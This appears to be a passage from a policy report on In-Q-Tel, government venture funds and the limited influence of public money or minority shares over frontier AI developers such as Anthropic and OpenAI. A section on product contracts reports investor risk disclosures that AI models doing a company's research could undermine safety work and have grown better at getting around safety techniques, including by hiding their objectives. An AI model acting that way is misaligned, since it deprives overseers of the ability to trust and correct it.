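In 2016 a Wall Street Journal investigation found that nearly half of In-Q-Tel's 11 trustees had a financial connection with a company it had funded. Szoldra, in *Some of the people investing the CIA's money in startups*, wrote that the finding raised a serious question about conflicts of interest. A trustee who owns part of a start-up, or sits on its board, may gain when In-Q-Tel invests, because the start-up receives money and other investors see the investment as a sign of approval. This could lead In-Q-Tel to fund a company that the agencies need less than another.

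The finding does not show that any trustee swayed a decision. People who understand start-ups well enough to oversee In-Q-Tel have often invested in several, so a board with no such ties would probably have less expertise. The usual safeguard is for a trustee to declare the interest and stay out of the decision. Outsiders can't easily check whether this happens at In-Q-Tel, because it publishes little about how it chooses companies.

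Forterra Systems, a Californian virtual reality company, was short of money and had products with little commercial appeal. According to the passage of the Journal article that SOFREP reproduces, In-Q-Tel invested, Forterra developed tools that the military could use, and government contracts followed. The Journal presented this as an example of a possible conflict of interest. It also looks like one of the clearer cases of In-Q-Tel changing what a company made, since few commercial customers were competing for the engineers' time.

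The Journal also reported that In-Q-Tel checked almost all its investment decisions with the CIA, although its founding terms do not require the agency's approval. If so, the CIA has more say over the choice of companies than In-Q-Tel's legal independence suggests. That may make it more likely that someone in the agency wants the product, but it also makes it harder to hold In-Q-Tel's trustees responsible when an investment turns out badly.

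The secrecy has a practical purpose, since foreign intelligence services could use a published list of everything the agencies are testing to work out what to prepare for. Some companies also accept the restriction as a condition of having such customers. The maker of the Molar Mic, for example, told German that he could not name a single buyer. But the public has to take In-Q-Tel's adoption figures on trust, and the most valuable uses may be ones that In-Q-Tel can never mention.

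Critics have also objected that In-Q-Tel, a taxpayer-funded charity, pays its chief executive about $2 million a year. Sue Gordon, the CIA officer who led the effort to get In-Q-Tel running, replied that the head of the arms maker Northrop Grumman earns far more, and that critics "don't write the story of what exists because of it". The comparison is a little generous to In-Q-Tel, which is far smaller than Northrop. Her second point assumes that the products In-Q-Tel backed would not exist without it, and In-Q-Tel has to show that case by case.

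### The copies

The 2001 panel advised In-Q-Tel not to take on customers outside the CIA until it had succeeded with the CIA, and told other agencies to study their own needs before setting up anything similar. As of March 2004, *Assessing National Security Venture Capitalist Initiatives* (2004) listed ventures at the Army, the Navy, the Pentagon's central staff and the national mapping agency, with the National Security Agency and Special Operations Command interested in starting their own. The Pentagon's version, the Defense Venture Catalyst Initiative, introduced venture-backed companies to military users but bought no shares.

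| Fund | Planned or initial money | Intended users | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnPoint Technologies (2002) | $25 million | US Army | Invested mainly in batteries and portable power; its managers later raised private funds |
| Red Planet Capital (2006) | About $75 million over five years | NASA | The White House proposed ending it in early 2007 |
| National Security Strategic Investment Fund (2018) | £85 million | UK security and defence bodies | Became a lasting part of UK policy |
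| NATO Innovation Fund (2022) | €1 billion | 24 NATO countries | Began investing directly in start-ups in 2024 |

OnPoint's focus on lighter batteries was sensible because both soldiers and many civilian companies wanted them, so the Army could expect private investors to pay for most of the research. One of OnPoint's investments, the battery maker A123 Systems, raised several hundred million dollars when it listed its shares in 2009, but went bankrupt in 2012. A123 had much larger investors and had sold its first batteries for power tools, so OnPoint could not have had much influence over the company's direction. The Army did not build OnPoint into a permanent institution as the CIA did with In-Q-Tel. A fund tied to one technology is also more vulnerable than In-Q-Tel, which could move from search engines to satellites as the agencies' problems changed.

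Red Planet Capital closed too early for anyone to judge its investments. NASA announced the fund in September 2006, and the president withdrew support in his budget proposal the following February. In-Q-Tel was equally unproven at that age, but the CIA's director had made it part of his strategy and Congress was willing to wait for a review. A venture fund usually needs five years or more to show successes, and a government can cancel it in any annual budget before then.

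The British fund is a joint venture between the government and the British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank. The bank supplies investment staff and a permanent home, and the security agencies supply the problems to be solved. This division of work resembles the one between In-Q-Tel and the CIA, and probably helps explain why the fund has lasted. Bowsher told the Council on Foreign Relations that the British government also finances In-Q-Tel International, jointly with the American and Australian governments. In-Q-Tel International invests in companies outside the United States, such as the New Zealand rocket company Rocket Lab. Each US agency still decides for itself whether foreign technology is safe enough to use.

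The NATO fund has much more money than In-Q-Tel had at the start, but a weaker link to any buyer. It operates mostly as an ordinary venture fund with a horizon of about 15 years, buying shares in start-ups and investing in other funds. Its investors are governments, but each country's defence ministry buys its own equipment under its own rules, so a company backed by the fund still has to persuade those ministries one at a time. The fund may well earn a return and keep some European companies in business without getting their products to soldiers any sooner.

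### The selection problem

By 2025, In-Q-Tel had funded 32 of the companies in the NatSec 100, an annual index of the fastest-growing venture-backed defence start-ups. That was far more than any other investor. This is good evidence that In-Q-Tel chooses well or that strong companies want it as a backer, but it provides little evidence on whether In-Q-Tel made them stronger.

Suppose 100 start-ups approach a fund. Forty are strong and each have a 70% chance of success, while the other 60 each have a 20% chance. The fund recognises strong companies, invests in 20 of them and then gives them no useful help. On average, 14 of the 20 succeed, or 70%. Of the 80 companies it turned down, 26 succeed, or about 33%. Comparing the two groups would make it look as if the fund had doubled its companies' chances, even though it had no effect on whether they succeeded.

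The bias can also run the other way. If the fund had chosen 20 weak companies and raised their chance of success from 20% to 35%, seven would have succeeded, compared with 36 (45%) of the 80 others. The fund would look like a failure even though three more companies had succeeded because of it. In-Q-Tel vets companies harder than most investors, but it also accepts some that commercial funds reject because the likely return is too low. Its raw success rate could therefore overstate or understate its effect.

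Adoption figures have a similar weakness. In-Q-Tel looks for products that match a problem an agency has already described, and an agency with an urgent problem might have found one of those products by itself. A researcher could measure In-Q-Tel's effect by comparing what agencies bought from two start-ups with similar products and finances, one that In-Q-Tel funded and one that it narrowly rejected. In-Q-Tel already writes up companies that it turns down, so it could make this comparison better than anyone else. The 2001 panel did not attempt it, and would have learned little from only 23 funded companies.

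### Research on government venture capital

*The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) examines the same problem in a much larger group, about 20,000 venture-backed companies in 25 countries. It compares companies backed only by private funds, only by government-sponsored funds, and by both. Companies with both kinds of backing raised more money than those with only private backing, and much more than those with only government backing. They were also more likely to go public or be acquired, mostly because they had raised more money.

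Countries and industries with more government venture capital also had more venture capital overall, which suggests that public funds were not simply displacing private ones. An earlier version of the paper found that mixed government and private backing helped when the government supplied a moderate part of the money and hurt when it supplied most of it. In-Q-Tel supplies a small share of each funding round, so it falls on the side where mixed backing helped.

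The study's statistical methods can only partly correct for selection, because a promising company may attract both kinds of investor and raise more money for reasons that do not appear in the data. The outcomes are also commercial, so a start-up that sells itself to a larger company counts as a success even if the buyer drops the product that a government wanted.

*Government, Venture Capital and the Growth of European High-Tech Entrepreneurial Firms* (Grilli and Murtinu, 2014) also found that government funds investing alone had a negligible effect on companies' growth. Joint investments with private investors raised sales, but only when the private investor led. This could be because private investors give better advice, or because government funds acting alone pursue aims other than sales. A government with other aims could still be satisfied with this result if it achieved them.

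Some of the most convincing studies concern programmes in which the government bought no shares. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) examined small research grants from the US Department of Energy. Officials had ranked the applicants, so Howell could compare companies just above the cut-off with those just below it, which were much alike apart from the money. A first grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10% to 19%. This comparison largely removes the selection problem, so the grants very probably caused the difference.

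*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2021) used a similar method to study US Air Force research contracts. In some competitions the Air Force specified the technology it wanted, while in others it invited companies to propose whatever they thought would be useful. Winning an open competition made a company more likely to raise venture capital and win further military business, but winning one where the Air Force specified the technology did not. This fits In-Q-Tel's early experience, when detailed requirements attracted a traditional contractor and a looser invitation attracted start-ups.

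These two studies weaken the case for buying shares, because small companies responded to public money and to a government's interest in their work even though the government held no shares in them. A fund that buys shares may still reach companies that would ignore a grant competition, and it gets some money back when they do well. Neither study tested those advantages.

### When the model seems to work

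In-Q-Tel's approach depends heavily on what happens after a company has spent In-Q-Tel's money. Suppose Larkspur spends $100,000 a month and finishes its offline translation software under a $300,000 work programme. The pilot goes well, but the analysts' agency needs 18 months to find the money and approve a purchase. Larkspur needs $1.8 million to survive until then. In-Q-Tel usually pays at most $500,000 for shares, which would cover five months.

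If Larkspur also sells to travellers and hospitals, private investors have a reason to fund the other 13 months. If the agency is its only customer, it may close before the order arrives, and In-Q-Tel will have paid for a successful pilot of a product that no one can buy. The Senate's proposed bridge fund would have helped with such gaps, but only for products that an official had promised to use.

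Someone in the agency also has to want the product enough to fight for it. In-Q-Tel can't place the order, but it can improve the chances of one by doing the testing itself, as it did when it fitted navigation chips from the Californian company ANELLO Photonics into uncrewed vehicles and helped evaluate them where GPS did not work.

The fund also needs a sponsor that will keep paying through several years of losses, which In-Q-Tel had and Red Planet Capital did not. The company must be small enough for a modest investment to matter. A few hundred thousand dollars and an introduction to the right official can change what a firm with ten engineers works on, especially one like Forterra that has few other customers. A123 had richer backers and a mass market to pursue, so a public investor with a small holding had much less to offer it.

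## Does the In-Q-Tel model fit companies that build frontier AI?

In-Q-Tel's method fits frontier AI companies poorly. They raise far more in one funding round than In-Q-Tel has invested in its history, they don't need an agency as a first customer, and much of what the public needs from them concerns their conduct rather than their products. Agencies can still pay for special versions of their models without owning shares, as the Pentagon does. The method works better for smaller AI companies, such as those that test models or adapt them to a particular job.

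### Five conditions

In-Q-Tel can change what a company makes when five conditions hold. First, its money matters to the company. Second, the agency it invests for is a valuable first customer. Third, the company can adapt the product for that agency without changing it for everyone else. Fourth, the product stays roughly as delivered, so the agency keeps using what it tested. Fifth, the public need concerns the product rather than the company's conduct.

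| Condition | Hardware supplier | Specialist software supplier | Frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The investor's money matters | Yes, while the company is small | Yes, while the company is small | No |
| The agency is a valuable first customer | Yes | Yes, partly for its reputation | No, though its approval has some value |
| The company can adapt the product separately | Yes | Yes | Partly |
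| The product stays as delivered | Yes | Mostly, if the agency runs it on its own computers | Only on a closed network, where it soon becomes dated |
| The public need lies in the product | Usually | Usually | Often not |

Quantum Systems, a German drone maker, shows how the method works with hardware. Its co-chief executive, Sven Kruck, told Reuters that American investors, including In-Q-Tel, helped it win work with the CIA and the FBI when German demand was much weaker. Kruck had little to gain from crediting In-Q-Tel, since some European politicians are uneasy about its links to American intelligence. A reconnaissance contract with US intelligence agencies brought in only modest business but helped establish the company's credibility, according to The Jerusalem Post's *CIA-backed investor helped top German drones firm break into US*. A drone maker can fit a different camera or radio for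 one buyer, and the drone stays that way until someone alters it. Quantum is now worth around $8 billion, so an investment of In-Q-Tel's usual size would hardly matter to it today.

Interset made software that looked for signs of intruders in how people used a computer network. It had raised about $20 million when In-Q-Tel invested in 2016. In-Q-Tel's usual maximum of $500,000 for shares would have added 2.5% to that, and a $3 million work programme would have added 15%. Fortune (2016) suggested that In-Q-Tel's backing gives security start-ups credibility with large corporate buyers. That makes sense, because a bank can't easily test such software against a real spy. Interset could also have kept a separate edition for an agency, and the agency could then have decided when to install updates.

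### Public money against AI valuations

Anthropic went public in November 2026. The price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). In-Q-Tel's entire 2024 revenue, about $108 million, would have bought 1.3 million of the company's roughly 18 billion shares.

| Sum of public money | Amount | Share of Anthropic it would buy at $1.5 trillion |
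|---|---|---|
| In-Q-Tel's usual maximum for buying shares | $500,000 | 0.00003% |
| In-Q-Tel's revenue for 2024 | $108 million | 0.007% |
| All of In-Q-Tel's assets in March 2025 | $981 million | 0.07% |
| The 37 federal deals that CFR had recorded by July 2026 | $27.6 billion | 1.8% |
| The price of a stake as large as the government's in Intel | $148.5 billion | 9.9% |

The same $500,000 would buy 50 new shares in Larkspur, the invented start-up, or just under 6% of the company.

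Anthropic also has many other investors. The share sale and a private placement alongside it raised about $119.5 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*), which is about 1,100 times In-Q-Tel's 2024 revenue. *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised another $65 billion in May. Some of its investors also bring things it can't easily get elsewhere. *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) names Google, Nvidia and TSMC among the main buyers in the share sale. Nvidia designs the chips that most AI developers use, and TSMC manufactures them.

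Now that Anthropic's shares trade on an exchange, In-Q-Tel could buy some without asking the company. But the money would go to whoever sold them, and In-Q-Tel would get no development agreement, board observer or private information.

In-Q-Tel might have done better to invest earlier, but it would have had very little time to do so. Anthropic's first funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million. In-Q-Tel now pays at most $5 million for a development agreement, which would have been only 4% of that round. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in December 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026. A small early stake would have made In-Q-Tel a great deal of money, but Anthropic would by now have no financial reason to listen to it.

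A developer that ran short of cash would have more reason to listen. In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Patterson thinks OpenAI has plenty of access to capital, while Mallaby thinks its finances are weak and says it really raised only about a third of the $122 billion it announced in its last funding deal. Even that third, about $41 billion, is nearly 400 times In-Q-Tel's 2024 revenue. If OpenAI did need rescuing, only a national treasury or a very large company could offer enough money to bargain with.

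### The government as a customer

In an older set of slides, In-Q-Tel says entrepreneurs who work with it gain revenue, a development contract and customer feedback. Frontier developers have little need for the revenue or the contract.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes for military use. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that each was worth up to $200 million. Spread over two years, the full sum would be $100 million a year, or about 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. But Anthropic then took in $11.5 billion in a single quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), and at that rate the contract would be only about 0.2% of its revenue. Civilian agencies and other governments also buy AI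 services, so the public sector's total share is higher.

Developers have been willing to sell to civilian agencies for almost nothing. In *오픈AI, 美 정부기관에 AI 모델 50% 할인 공급키로*, 정 (2026) reports for the Korean site iNews24 that OpenAI offered federal agencies its service for $1 a year in 2025 and Anthropic offered similar terms. Google and xAI then charged less than 50 cents, and Microsoft gave its chatbot away for a year. OpenAI has since moved from a flat fee to charging for use, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*. Under its new agreement, which runs from October 2026 to the end of 2028, governments pay half price for what they use and no licence fee. McGreevy and Mizell (2026) report in *Trump admin partners with OpenAI to equip federal employees with artificial intelligence* that there is no minimum spend.

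The licence fee is normally $15 per user per month, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. OpenAI says more than a million public employees use ChatGPT. At the normal price, their licences would cost at least $180 million a year, more than In-Q-Tel's total revenue. Many agencies would probably not have paid the normal price, so OpenAI is giving up less than that. Still, it is giving up revenue to get more of the government work that In-Q-Tel pays companies to take an interest in.

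The developers presumably expect some of these users to become profitable later, and they also value the government's approval. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over military use of its models, the company told a judge that it could lose as much as billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. Anthropic was asking the court to act quickly, so it had a reason to give a high figure. But even $2 billion would be 20 times what its Pentagon contract could have brought in each year. Because private customers may follow its lead, a government can put much more pressure on a developer than its own purchases suggest, even if it holds no shares.

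Feedback may be the most useful thing an agency can still offer frontier developers. They hear from huge numbers of ordinary users, but they can't see how an intelligence analyst weighs a doubtful report or where a model goes wrong on classified material. Palantir's engineers got this kind of feedback in trials that In-Q-Tel helped arrange. A frontier developer can get it under a contract, if its engineers have security clearances.

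### One model for everyone

A frontier AI company can rarely fix its product for one customer as simply as Altaeros fixed its balloon. After the balloon tore during a demonstration, Altaeros bought stronger fabric.

A frontier developer trains a large model and sells all its customers access to it. Customers send questions over the internet to computers that the developer controls or rents, and receive answers without ever holding the model itself. The developer shapes the model's behaviour through training, adjusting billions of numerical weights until the model tends to respond as the developer wants. No single line of code determines when the model refuses a request or how it reads a map. More training can change these behaviours, but it may also change others, so the developer has to test the model again.

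The developer also keeps replacing the model, so by the time an agency has spent six months testing one version, the developer may have moved on to another with different strengths and faults. OpenAI's agreement with the US government lasts 27 months and will probably cover several generations of models. The agency therefore has to keep testing, whereas a buyer of throwable cameras can test the design once and check later deliveries against it.

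### Versions built for governments

A developer can still do a lot for one customer without changing the model that everyone else uses. Suppose an agency wants help reading intercepted messages in an uncommon dialect. The cheapest step is to give the model standing instructions and a dictionary. The developer can also connect the model to the agency's files so it can look up names and places. If that doesn't work well enough, the developer can train a copy of the model on messages in the dialect. Finally, it can install the copy on a classified network, where the agency decides when to replace it.

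The Pentagon has paid for work of this kind. Biddle found that the prototypes from the 2025 contracts became the basis for AI tools that the military now uses on its classified networks. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a family of models for national security customers. The company said these models refused less often when working with classified material and were better at languages that matter to the agencies. So a government can pay for an adapted frontier model without becoming a shareholder.

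These versions are harder to keep up to date than a start-up's special edition. Suppose a developer releases a new model every six months and needs four months to retrain and test the copy for the agency. The agency then has the latest model for only two months in every six. It can shorten the gap by asking for fewer changes, or accept an older model it knows well. If it wants its changes carried over to new models, it also has to pay for them again each time.

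A government version may also be less cautious than the public one. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes a contract document that called for "minimal refusal rates", meaning the model should refuse as few military requests as possible. OpenAI says the document was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation while the Pentagon looked into the matter.

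If OpenAI's account is right, the Pentagon tried to use a contract to change how a model behaves, and the company refused the clause but kept the Pentagon as a customer. A stake of the size In-Q-Tel takes would not have helped the Pentagon insist on the clause. Whether the clause would have served the public is also debatable. A bomb disposal team needs a model that will discuss explosives, but a model that hardly ever refuses could help an official break the law.

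### What a product contract leaves out

Many of the risks that worry governments arise inside the company, before any customer receives a model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reviewed the warnings Anthropic gave investors before selling its shares. Anthropic said its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including its safety research. If those models misbehaved, they could undermine that work or introduce faults into later models. It also said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives.

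In-Q-Tel's agreements cover how a company adapts a product for an agency. In-Q-Tel has seldom needed anything broader, because its start-ups mostly make things like cameras and search tools, which do little harm to the public during development. A similar agreement with Anthropic could let an agency specify its own version of Claude perfectly, but the agency would still have no say in how the company supervises the models Anthropic's staff use, how it guards its weights or when it decides that a new model is safe enough to release.

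In principle, an investor could pay for better conduct as it pays for a new feature, but the price would be much higher. Anthropic takes in $11.5 billion a quarter, or about $3.8 billion a month. Suppose a new model would raise that by 10%, and a government wants the company to spend an extra month testing it. The delay would cost about $380 million in sales, or nearly $13 million a day. In-Q-Tel's maximum payment of $5 million would cover less than ten hours of the delay. That amount might cover an additional study by outside experts, run alongside the company's own tests without delaying the release.

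### Where the method still fits

In-Q-Tel does better with companies that build on frontier models. Most agencies can use an existing general-purpose model, but they need someone to connect it to old databases, check its answers and fit it into the way their staff work. *Lumbra gets $25M in backing to help intelligence community deploy reliable AI* (Wheatley, 2026) describes one such company, Lumbra, which wants to help intelligence agencies use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. A $3 million work programme would equal 12% of the $25 million Lumbra raised, enough to influence what its engineers work on.

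Companies that build products on frontier models depend on the developers of those models, however. A developer can raise its prices, withdraw a model they rely on or launch a competing product. In-Q-Tel can reduce this risk by favouring companies whose software works with several models, including ones whose weights anyone can download. Early-stage developers that train smaller models for particular jobs also suit In-Q-Tel's approach, because they still need money and customers.

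Companies that make testing, security and interpretability tools are probably the most promising group. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. In-Q-Tel says Dreadnode, one of its investments, helps customers evaluate and test models, with a focus on how attackers might use or break them. It has also invested in Fiddler AI, whose software helps explain a model's predictions and sends an alert when the model's performance slips, according to Intelligence Community News' *In-Q-Tel invests in Fiddler AI*. All five conditions hold for companies like these. They are small, and an intelligence agency is a demanding early customer whose approval should impress banks and hospitals. The tool itself also meets the public need.

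In-Q-Tel's staff also have some knowledge of AI. In slides on auditing AI, In-Q-Tel (2023) advised agencies to judge a model by both its accuracy and the harm it could do in a particular use, and to include people other than data scientists in the audit team. An agency needs such advice whichever developer it buys from.

Better tools would influence frontier developers only indirectly. A government tester with a good tool might find a dangerous fault that the developer had missed, and a developer might buy a tool because it is better than its own. But many interpretability tools need access to a model's weights, and if the model is private, only its developer can grant that access. In-Q-Tel could therefore fund an excellent tool and still be unable to use it on the most important models.

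An agreement announced in October 2026 may help with In-Q-Tel's long-standing difficulty turning trials into purchases. The Pentagon's critical technologies office will work with the CIA and In-Q-Tel in six areas, including applied AI, and will look for officials willing to adopt each product. The office aims to get prototypes into battlefield evaluations within 12 months, according to *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* (2026). If it succeeds, small AI companies won't have to survive as long between a successful pilot and an order.

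### What a state can offer besides money

Governments also have things that frontier developers can't get from investors, such as classified data. A spy agency's satellite images and intercepted messages could make a model much better at the agency's work. But a developer could not safely train its public model on this data, because the model might reveal secrets to other customers. Classified data would therefore improve the government's version but give the developer little to sell elsewhere.

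Expert testers are more widely useful. A developer can't fully judge whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Anthropic said in August 2025 that it had worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to build a filter that separates worrying questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The government supplied knowledge that Anthropic lacked, which made Anthropic's product safer for everyone. The same agency became an In-Q-Tel partner in 2026, according to In-Q-Tel (2026), so In-Q-Tel could try to arrange similar work with smaller developers.

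Threat intelligence could be valuable as well. Suppose an agency learns that a foreign service is trying to recruit a contractor who maintains a developer's computers. The developer could not reliably buy that warning with any amount of private money, and would act on it at once. Agencies may withhold such warnings for fear of exposing their sources, especially if few people at the company have clearances. A small group of cleared security staff might solve that problem, though a board observer would not.

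Energy and permits could be worth more to a developer than anything else on this list. Data centres use a lot of electricity, and a developer may have to wait for permission to build one or connect it to the grid. If a new data centre would add $1 billion a year to a developer's profits, getting permission six months earlier would be worth $500 million, nearly five times In-Q-Tel's 2024 revenue. A government could offer faster decisions, or public land near a power station, to developers that meet a published security standard or admit outside testers.

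The government would have to be careful about using data centre permits as leverage over AI developers. Officials usually must apply the same permit rules to every applicant, and a developer could go to court if they delayed its permit to win an unrelated favour. Local authorities control many of the decisions, and they may care more about water and noise than about model weights. The government also loses most of its leverage once the data centre is running, unless the developer has agreed to lasting conditions.

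In-Q-Tel could act as a go-between in some of these exchanges, since it employs technical staff who understand both sides. A developer might find it easier to talk to In-Q-Tel than to an agency that could also investigate or sanction it. In-Q-Tel could do this without buying any of the developer's shares.

### The six public needs

In-Q-Tel's method could meet two of the six public needs fairly well and help with another two.

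| Public need | Could the method meet it? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions suited to government work | Yes | A development contract, such as those the Pentagon already uses |
| Protection of model weights from theft | Partly | Better security tools and warnings about foreign spies |
| Access for outside testers before release | Partly | Better tests and testers, but no right of entry |
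| Safety measures that cost the company money or time | No | The payments are tiny compared with the cost |
| Products for needs with little profit in them | Yes, with changes | Contracts with small companies that build on frontier models |
| A public share of the gains | No | The stakes would be too small |

In-Q-Tel would help a developer protect its model weights if it lacked a suitable tool or did not know about a threat. But In-Q-Tel could not make a developer accept slower research or more intrusive staff checks if managers thought the existing defences were good enough.

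In-Q-Tel's method suits low-profit products in one respect, because a small start-up can make many of them with a rented AI model. For example, a few engineers could write a program that monitors a water utility's control system for intruders. But In-Q-Tel prefers companies that can also sell to private customers, and small water utilities have little to spend. A government that wanted such products would have to relax that preference or promise to buy the finished program for the utilities. It would also need a sponsor outside the intelligence agencies, such as a health department with a budget for tools against rare diseases.

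The public would gain almost no money from a stake that In-Q-Tel could afford. If In-Q-Tel had spent all its 2024 revenue on Anthropic shares and they had then doubled in value, the profit would have been $108 million, or about 32 cents per person in the United States.

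## How much influence do shareholders without control have over AI companies?

Outside shareholders can change very little at a frontier AI company by voting. Founders hold most of the votes at Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta, and a non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have still gained a great deal from investing in AI developers, including huge computing orders and rights to use the developers' models. They gained most of this through contracts signed alongside the investments and because the developers needed computing power. But investors have sometimes had influence that no contract gave them, most clearly after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023.

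### Who holds the votes

OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015 and set up a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors got the rest. Later funding rounds have presumably reduced these percentages, but the foundation appoints all the directors and can replace them at any time, regardless of the size of its stake. Microsoft's slightly larger stake did not entitle it to any board seats.

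OpenAI had made no public securities filing by 14 November 2026, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026). Outsiders know OpenAI's voting rules mainly from its own announcements and the terms it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special shares that largely determine who runs the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, holds one and uses it to elect a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders hold the other through a company they own. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else, including the choice of the remaining directors. Neither share carries any claim on profits.

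The public can buy Anthropic's Class A shares, which carry one vote each but together can never carry more than 49.9% of the votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Since Anthropic has roughly 18 billion shares, the seven founders own about 9% of the company and hold more than half of the votes. Employees have a separate class of shares, which lets them vote only on certain matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

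Outside investors had more formal power at Anthropic before it listed its shares, when holders of its voting preferred shares elected one of the seven directors (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Now the founders' special share decides every seat that the trust does not fill, so a government that bought shares on the stock exchange could not elect a director.

Founders also dominate the other large developers. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google, because their shares carry ten votes each. According to the trading platform Webull, Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk has significant voting power at SpaceX through a similar arrangement. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* notes that SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI. SpaceX has sold shares to the public since June 2026, but a government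 that bought some to influence xAI would be paying mostly for rockets and satellites and would have little say over any of the businesses.

The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* describes supervoting shares as a way to protect founders from shareholder pressure. These shares protect founders equally well whether a shareholder wants quick profits or more safety testing.

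### What a 5% shareholder could do

Suppose Larkspur, the invented company from earlier sections, has become a listed AI developer with Anthropic's voting arrangement. Its founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes, and its 1,000 ordinary shares split the other 49.9%. A government buys 5% of the ordinary shares (50 shares) and wants Larkspur to let independent experts test each new model before release.

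The government's shares carry about 2.5% of the votes. Even if the government persuaded every other ordinary shareholder to support it, the founders would win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Its shares could matter if most of the founders could not agree on how to use their special share. Under Anthropic's rules, the special share's votes would then follow the split among the Class A shares, and the government's holding would count for 5% of the total, which might decide a close vote. The special share also lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, but the trust would still choose most of the board.

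A five per cent stake in Anthropic would be about 900 million shares, nearly as many as the 980 million in the public offering that Anthropic (2026) announced, and would cost about $75 billion at the offering price of $83 a share.

Most of a shareholder's other rights don't grow with its holding, so the government could get them for much less.

| What the government could do | Smallest holding it would need | What it could get |
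|---|---|---|
| Put a proposal to the annual meeting | $2,000 of shares held for three years, or $25,000 held for one | An advisory vote and some publicity |
| Ask to inspect records | One share, and a proper purpose | Board minutes and papers, after the event |
| Sue directors for neglecting a serious risk | One share, held when the neglect occurred | Damages for the company, and perhaps better supervision |
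| Sue directors for failing to weigh the public purpose | $2 million of shares, or 2% of the company if that is less | A court ruling against an extreme decision |

The thresholds for proposals come from a long-standing rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets. Most proposals are advisory, so directors can ignore them even if they pass. If 60% of Larkspur's ordinary votes supported independent testing and the founders opposed it, the proposal would get about 30% of all votes and fail. Newspapers could still report that most outside investors wanted the tests, and a board that cares about its reputation might respond. But the founders of Alphabet and Meta have repeatedly defeated shareholder proposals to give every share one vote, despite wide support for them among outside investors. In late 2025 the commission stopped reviewing most companies' reasons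 for leaving proposals off the ballot.

The government could learn more by inspecting the company's records. Delaware law gives this right to any shareholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating mismanagement for which there is some credible evidence. Since a reform in 2025, the right has mostly covered formal records, including board minutes and the papers directors received. If Larkspur's directors had discussed a failed safety test, the government might be able to read what they decided. It could not demand the model's weights, and it would probably not get test results that engineers never showed the board. The records would also usually arrive too late to affect the release.

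Larkspur's managers could choose to tell the government more, but US rules restrict a listed company from giving important news to one investor before the rest of the market. The government would normally have to promise to keep the information secret, and it could not trade on it.

A shareholder can also sue directors on the company's behalf. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a case to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The shareholder argued that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. An AI company whose directors never asked about theft of its models might face a similar case. But directors who receive regular reports and take warnings seriously can usually defend themselves. A court also would not order Larkspur to adopt the tests that the government preferred.

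*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that at most AI laboratories, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. A 5% shareholder at Larkspur would be in almost the same position.

### What directors may do for a public-minded shareholder

The government would have a better chance if Larkspur's directors already agreed with it, because directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to act. Delaware law requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose in its filing is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run.

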